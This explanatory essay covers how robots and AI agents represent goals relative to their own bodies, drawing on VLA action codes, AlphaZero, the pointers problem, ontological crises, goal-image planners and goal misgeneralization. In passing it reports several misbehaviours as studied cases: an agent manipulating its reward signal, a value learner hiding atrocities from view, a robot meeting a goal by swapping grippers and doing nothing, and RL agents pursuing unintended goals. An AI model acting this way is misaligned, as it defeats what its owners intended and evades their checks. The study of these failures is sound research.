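Some VLAs, including OpenVLA, output movements as codes from a fixed vocabulary. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) tested whether these codes preserve the distinctions between verbs such as "fold", "push" and "turn". They used 27,271 recordings of a real robot arm from BridgeData V2, each labelled with one of 17 verbs, taken from the instruction for that recording.

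A small network that received the original movements identified the verbs with an average F1 of 0.53. When it received codes from three common methods instead, its score fell to between 0.35 and 0.43. Developers usually choose codes that reconstruct the movement accurately. Confusing a flip with another movement can add little reconstruction error, so the two may get the same code even though people describe them with different verbs. That code alone then fails the recoverability condition. A better decoder might still find the distinction in whole sequences of codes, so the drop in F1 doesn't prove that they have lost it.

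Li and colleagues then trained new codes, this time also requiring that a frozen vision-language model be able to reproduce the instruction from them. One of the new codes stood for "flip" 98% of the time. Another covered turning movements and included the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes turning a lever without using the word "turn".

A VLA trained with these codes completed 71.9% of simulated tasks, while one trained with codes of the same design but without the language requirement completed 42.7%. The verbs became only slightly easier to read from the codes, with F1 rising from 0.37 to 0.39. Li and colleagues say they haven't established why the success rate improved so much.

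These verbs describe what the robot did, so they belong with planned actions. They also depend less on the robot's body than one might expect. Pictures of the scene before and after the movement provided 1.48 of the 2.72 bits needed to identify the verb, and the movement itself added only 0.06. People often name an action after its result, and a robot with a different arm can produce the same result.

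### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

People can also learn concepts from a machine. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in the form of directions in AlphaZero's activity that distinguished the move sequences it preferred from inferior ones. They kept the concepts that they could teach to another network and that seemed to go beyond what human games contain. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better on new positions afterward.

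The study had only four players, and practice may account for part of their improvement. But the grandmasters learned from examples, which suggests that people can learn to use a concept that has no existing human name or even a verbal definition.

Chess avoids the hardest part of the problem with the cups, because AlphaZero and a grandmaster have the same legal moves in any position. AlphaZero was better at choosing among them, so the concepts it had to teach concern plans rather than affordances. A person learning from a robot would also have to learn what its gripper can do, which should be possible in principle because people can measure both the gripper and the cup. The robot may not be able to learn a human concept unless training first changes its features.

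## How do agent-relative representations affect the specification of goals?

Suppose a robot's owner can give it either a world-directed goal, "the block is in the bowl", or an agent-directed goal, "I put the block in the bowl". While the robot works alone, both goals lead to the same movements. If another robot puts the block in first, the robot has nothing left to do under the world-directed goal, but under the agent-directed goal it has to take the block out and put it back in. If the robot puts the block in itself and a child later removes it, the robot has to return it to meet the world-directed goal, but has already achieved the agent-directed one.

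A robot can check a world-directed goal using agent-relative features. If the block is 30 cm to the left of the gripper and the bowl is 10 cm to the left, the two are 20 cm apart. If the gripper moves 5 cm to the right, the distances become 35 cm and 15 cm, but the difference is still 20 cm. Egocentric positions cause no problem here because the robot's own position cancels out. The robot can't cancel itself out of affordances in the same way, so if it knows only that the gripper can reach both the block and the bowl, it can't work out whether the block is in the bowl.

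### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth asks what it would take for an AI to pursue the things a person cares about. He models the person as an agent who has a model of the world and acts to maximise the expected value of a utility function. Most variables in this model are latent, meaning that the person infers them instead of observing them directly. Trees and other people's feelings are latent, while the light reaching the eye is not. The argument has four steps:

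- Utility depends mostly on latent variables, because people care about trees and other people rather than patterns of light.
- It depends on the true values of these variables, not on the person's estimates. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is happy wants the friend to be happy, and may never find out.
- A latent variable belongs to the person's model and may match nothing in the world. A person can care about the happiness of ghosts.
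- An AI that uses the person's model will therefore share the person's mistakes, but if it uses a better model of its own, the inputs to the utility function may not exist there.

The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in the AI's model, correspond to the person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. In Wentworth's example of one way to get this wrong, an AI learns values by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but they can't object to what the pictures leave out, so the AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

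One reply is that an advanced AI will understand English, so it will know what people mean by "tree" or "happy". But developers would still have to train it to act on that meaning, a task some regard as a separate problem of motivation. The AI and its developers could also use the same word for different concepts, as physicists have used "gravity" for different things in successive theories.

Another reply is that the AI should adopt the person's beliefs along with their utility function. A plan that relies on beliefs the person rejects will look bad to them, even if the AI has the utility function right. Human beliefs are often wrong, so supporters of this reply mean the beliefs people would endorse on reflection. People already revise what they care about when they learn that something doesn't exist, and the AI could learn how they would want to make those revisions.

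Wentworth accepts that many latent variables match real patterns, in line with the natural abstraction hypothesis. But "fits in an 8 cm gripper" is also a real pattern, and it may not be the one that the person specifying the goal meant.

### Ontological crises

A similar problem arises when an agent replaces its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, which would leave the goal without a definite meaning.

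The utility function U assigns a value to each state of the old model, O₀. De Blanc proposes finding a map φ from the states of the new model, O₁, to those of O₀, so that the agent can value a new state s at U(φ(s)). He chooses φ and a map in the opposite direction without using the states' names, by comparing two ways of predicting what an action will do. The agent can predict directly in one model, or translate the state into the other model, predict there and translate back. The best maps make these predictions agree as closely as possible, along with the two models' predictions of what the sensors will show.

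De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new model to the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The goal remained the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

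One could avoid the crisis by defining goals in terms of what the agent senses, since its sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because an agent's builders usually care about its effects on the world, and an agent rewarded for a signal may manipulate the signal. He calls his own method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change, and he leaves open what to do if someone replaces them.

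Suppose a robot's model has three possible states for a cup: on the table and liftable, on the table and not liftable, or in the gripper. The goal is to leave no liftable cup on the table. Someone then replaces the 8 cm gripper with a 12 cm one, and the robot builds a new model with the same three states and the same links between them. De Blanc requires two models with identical structure to match exactly, whatever their labels, so "liftable" translates to "liftable" and the goal now includes a 10 cm cup that it used to exclude. If the sensors also reported each cup's width, there would be some reason to match cups by width instead.

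### A goal that changes with the gripper

Suppose a robot's owner wants cups less than 8 cm wide on the shelf and all other cups left on the table. The cups are 5, 7, 10 and 13 cm wide, and the robot's gripper opens to 8 cm. The robot could represent the goal by width or by whether it can pick up each cup.

| Gripper opens to | Cups to shelve if the goal uses width | Cups to shelve if the goal uses graspability |
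|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 5 and 7 cm | None |
| 6 cm | 5 and 7 cm | 5 cm |
| 8 cm | 5 and 7 cm | 5 and 7 cm |
| 12 cm | 5 and 7 cm | 5, 7 and 10 cm |

The two goals match only when the robot has the 8 cm gripper. With the 12 cm gripper, the affordance goal makes the robot shelve a cup that the owner wanted left alone. With the 6 cm gripper, the affordance goal is met while the 7 cm cup is still on the table, whereas the width goal would still give the robot a reason to ask someone else to move that cup. A robot that could choose its own gripper could achieve the affordance goal by fitting the 4 cm one and doing nothing else.

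The owner could instead specify "cups that an 8 cm gripper can hold", regardless of which gripper the robot has. But a network that represents only whether a cup fits its current gripper couldn't evaluate this goal once the robot had a different gripper.

Sometimes the owner wants the goal to change with the robot's abilities. If the instruction is "pick up any toys you can reach" and the robot gets a longer arm, it should pick up more toys.

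### Planning towards a photograph

Robots that plan with latent world models often receive their goals as images. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, encode a photograph of the desired scene as a latent state z_g. The world model predicts the latent state ẑ that would follow each of many candidate action sequences, and the planner looks for the sequence with the lowest cost

C = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²

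The planner finds an action sequence by sampling several, keeping the best, sampling new ones near those, and repeating. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans in much the same way but measures distance by summing absolute differences instead of squared ones. The robot executes the first action, takes a new image and plans again. According to *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026), only this distance determines which candidate sequence ranks highest.

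A goal image can't specify that the robot should be the one to put a block in a bowl, because the result looks the same whoever put the block there. But goal images usually show the robot's arm, and world models tend to encode the arm's pose well. DINO-WM also adds readings from the robot's own body to the latent state when they are available. The goal then includes the arm's pose as well as the rest of the scene.

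Suppose a latent state contains just two numbers, the positions in centimetres of a block and a gripper along a table. The block starts at 0. In the goal photograph, the block is at 20 and the gripper is at 50 because someone moved it out of the way before taking the picture. The planner compares three plans.

| Plan | Final block position | Final gripper position | Cost with the arm | Cost without the arm |
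|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the block to 20 and stop | 20 | 20 | 0² + 30² = 900 | 0 |
| Leave the block and move the gripper to 50 | 0 | 50 | 20² + 0² = 400 | 400 |
| Carry the block to 20, then withdraw | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Withdrawing after the delivery is best on either measure, but it takes more steps. If the planner can't plan that many steps ahead, it will leave the block where it is and move only the gripper. Absolute differences give the same preference, 20 against 30. If another robot had already delivered the block, this planner would still move its own gripper to 50.

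Giving the gripper's term a weight below 4/9 would reverse the preference. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, use a cost with an adjustable weight of this kind:

C = (difference between images) + α × (difference between body readings)

Setting α to zero removes the body readings from the goal, but the arm still appears in the images.

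Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured how strongly arm and object positions affect the planning cost in Terver and colleagues' released planner. They varied the two positions independently in nine simulated object-moving tasks. Shifting only the hand by 5 cm raised the cost 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object off target by the success threshold. The planner failed all 72 episodes on six of these tasks, even when the true simulator replaced the world model's predictions. It succeeded 96% of the time on a task that required only moving the arm to a target position.

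The features contained the object's position, since a linear probe could recover it to within the margin for success. The planner failed because its cost function gave this information too little weight. A goal defined by distance in a world model's latent space may hardly depend on an agent-independent property, even if a probe can find that property in the model.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*, found the same problem with a different test. They ran 300 candidate action sequences from each of 360 starting states in a simulator and compared the resulting images with the goal image. Patches showing the object accounted for only 3% of the difference, compared with 33% for the robot and 64% for the background. In this type of network, each patch's features also depend on the rest of the image, so the arm may account for part of the background's share. Where some candidates succeeded and others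 failed, the cost ranked a success above a failure 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

### Removing the arm from the goal

The most direct remedy is to compare only the object. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the agent an outline of the target instead of a whole image. *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (2026) calculates the cost from separate representations of the objects.

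Liu and Ding trained a network to convert an object's visual features into coordinates for its position. The network learned to do this from the robot's joint angles, which show how far a held object has moved because it moves with the gripper. With these coordinates as the cost, a robot completed 15 of 21 placement tasks, as many as with the object's true position. It completed nine with the best cost based on the original features. The training images left out the arm, and when the arm was visible in the test, the robot completed only 12 or nine tasks, depending on the encoder. The simulator also supplied the object's outline and the outcome of every candidate plan, which a real robot would have to estimate.

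If the planning objective ignores the arm, every approach to the block gets the same score, because the gripper can't change the block's position before touching it. V-JEPA 2-AC deals with this in pick-and-place tasks by using three goal images, which show the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The arm's pose is a useful part of the first goal. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box.

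*Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* (2026) separates these stages in a block-lifting task. The planner first tries to give the robot's hand the same position relative to the block as in the goal image, wherever the block is now. It then removes the hand from the cost function and compares only the block's position with the goal. The goal is therefore agent-relative until the hand is in place and agent-independent afterwards.

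Sakib and colleagues trained a new cost function on the hand's distance from the object before contact and the object's distance from its destination afterwards. Planning with this cost function solved 68% of episodes when the planner used the true simulator, but almost none when it used the world model's own predictions. They then kept the original cost function but replaced the final goal image with a frame 20 steps ahead in a successful demonstration. The robot, again planning with the true simulator, solved 65 of the 72 episodes it had previously failed.

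The finished method, Graph Anchors, finds such nearby targets in the world model's training recordings. It raised the success rate from 5% to 71% when pushing a T-shaped block to a distant goal. The method works because matching the recorded arm poses usually moves the object too. But the target is still mostly an arm pose, so if the object slipped away, the robot could keep matching the recorded poses without moving the object.

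Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, replaced the distance. They added noise to the representation of the goal and measured how well the world model could restore it when given a candidate action sequence. Restoring it is easier when those actions are likely to reach the goal. A real arm completed 85 of 100 trials with this measure, compared with 60 using the distance. It completed 94 when it received typed instructions instead of goal images. The representation of the goal still includes the robot's body state, so these gains don't show that the arm's pose became less important.

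A cost can also reflect too little of what the agent can do. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) studied a ball that has to reach a place on the other side of a wall. Just before the wall, the ball looks close to the goal, although it still has to travel through a doorway. They trained a small network to give later images in successful runs a lower cost than earlier ones, and success rose from 27 to 49 of 50 trials. The goal was still a place in the room, but the cost now reflected the routes available to the ball, so a ball that could jump the wall would need a different cost for the same goal.

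### Which goal did the agent learn?

Agents trained by reward may learn a goal that nobody specified. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this behaviour.

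An agent could have done well in training by pursuing the coin, heading for the right-hand end of the level, or just running right. Moving the coin shows that many agents weren't pursuing it, but not whether they had learned to seek a position or favor an action. A level where the route to the end first leads left would distinguish these two possibilities.

The researchers' maze experiment comes close to such a test. A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner, and it often still went there after the cheese had moved. The corner's position explains this better than a habit of moving up and right, which would not reliably get the mouse there because mazes require detours. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later examined a mouse network of this kind, found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, and could partly control where the mouse went by editing them. The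 network therefore used the cheese's position, but it also had other goals, and which one prevailed depended on the maze.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents used keys to open chests. The training levels had more chests than keys, so every key was useful. In levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need. A key is valuable because it lets the agent open a chest, an affordance it loses once no chests are left. The agents had learned to pursue keys whether or not the keys still had that affordance.

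*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When the expert was replaced by a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and lost reward. It appears to have learned the agent-relative goal of staying close to its partner.

These experiments changed the agent's surroundings but not its body, so they couldn't reveal a goal such as "collect the things I can lift", which might produce the right behaviour until the agent became stronger.

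### Goals that should be about the agent

Sometimes a goal needs to specify who does something. Suppose a robot is helping a patient practise hand movements, and the exercise is to put blocks in a bowl. If the robot's goal is "the blocks are in the bowl", it can achieve the goal by doing the exercise itself. The goal should be "the patient puts the blocks in the bowl". A photograph of the final scene can't express this goal because it doesn't show who moved the blocks.

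Limits on a robot's behaviour also often refer to the robot itself. "Don't push people" differs from "minimise the number of people who get pushed", because the second rule would let a robot push one person to stop another robot from pushing two. Moral philosophers make a similar distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral rules.

Even these limits may need units that don't depend on the body. If a robot may use at most half its grip strength, a hand that can exert 40 newtons may squeeze with 20, while one that can exert 100 may squeeze with 50. A cup that breaks at 30 newtons is then safe only with the weaker hand, whereas a fixed limit of 20 newtons protects it from both.

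Affordances can be useful in rules that should become stricter as a robot becomes more capable. Suppose a household robot has to ask before opening any locked cabinet it can open. If it gets a stronger hand, the rule covers more cabinets. But if the rule instead lets the robot empty any cabinet it can open, the robot will be allowed to empty more cabinets when it gets the stronger hand.
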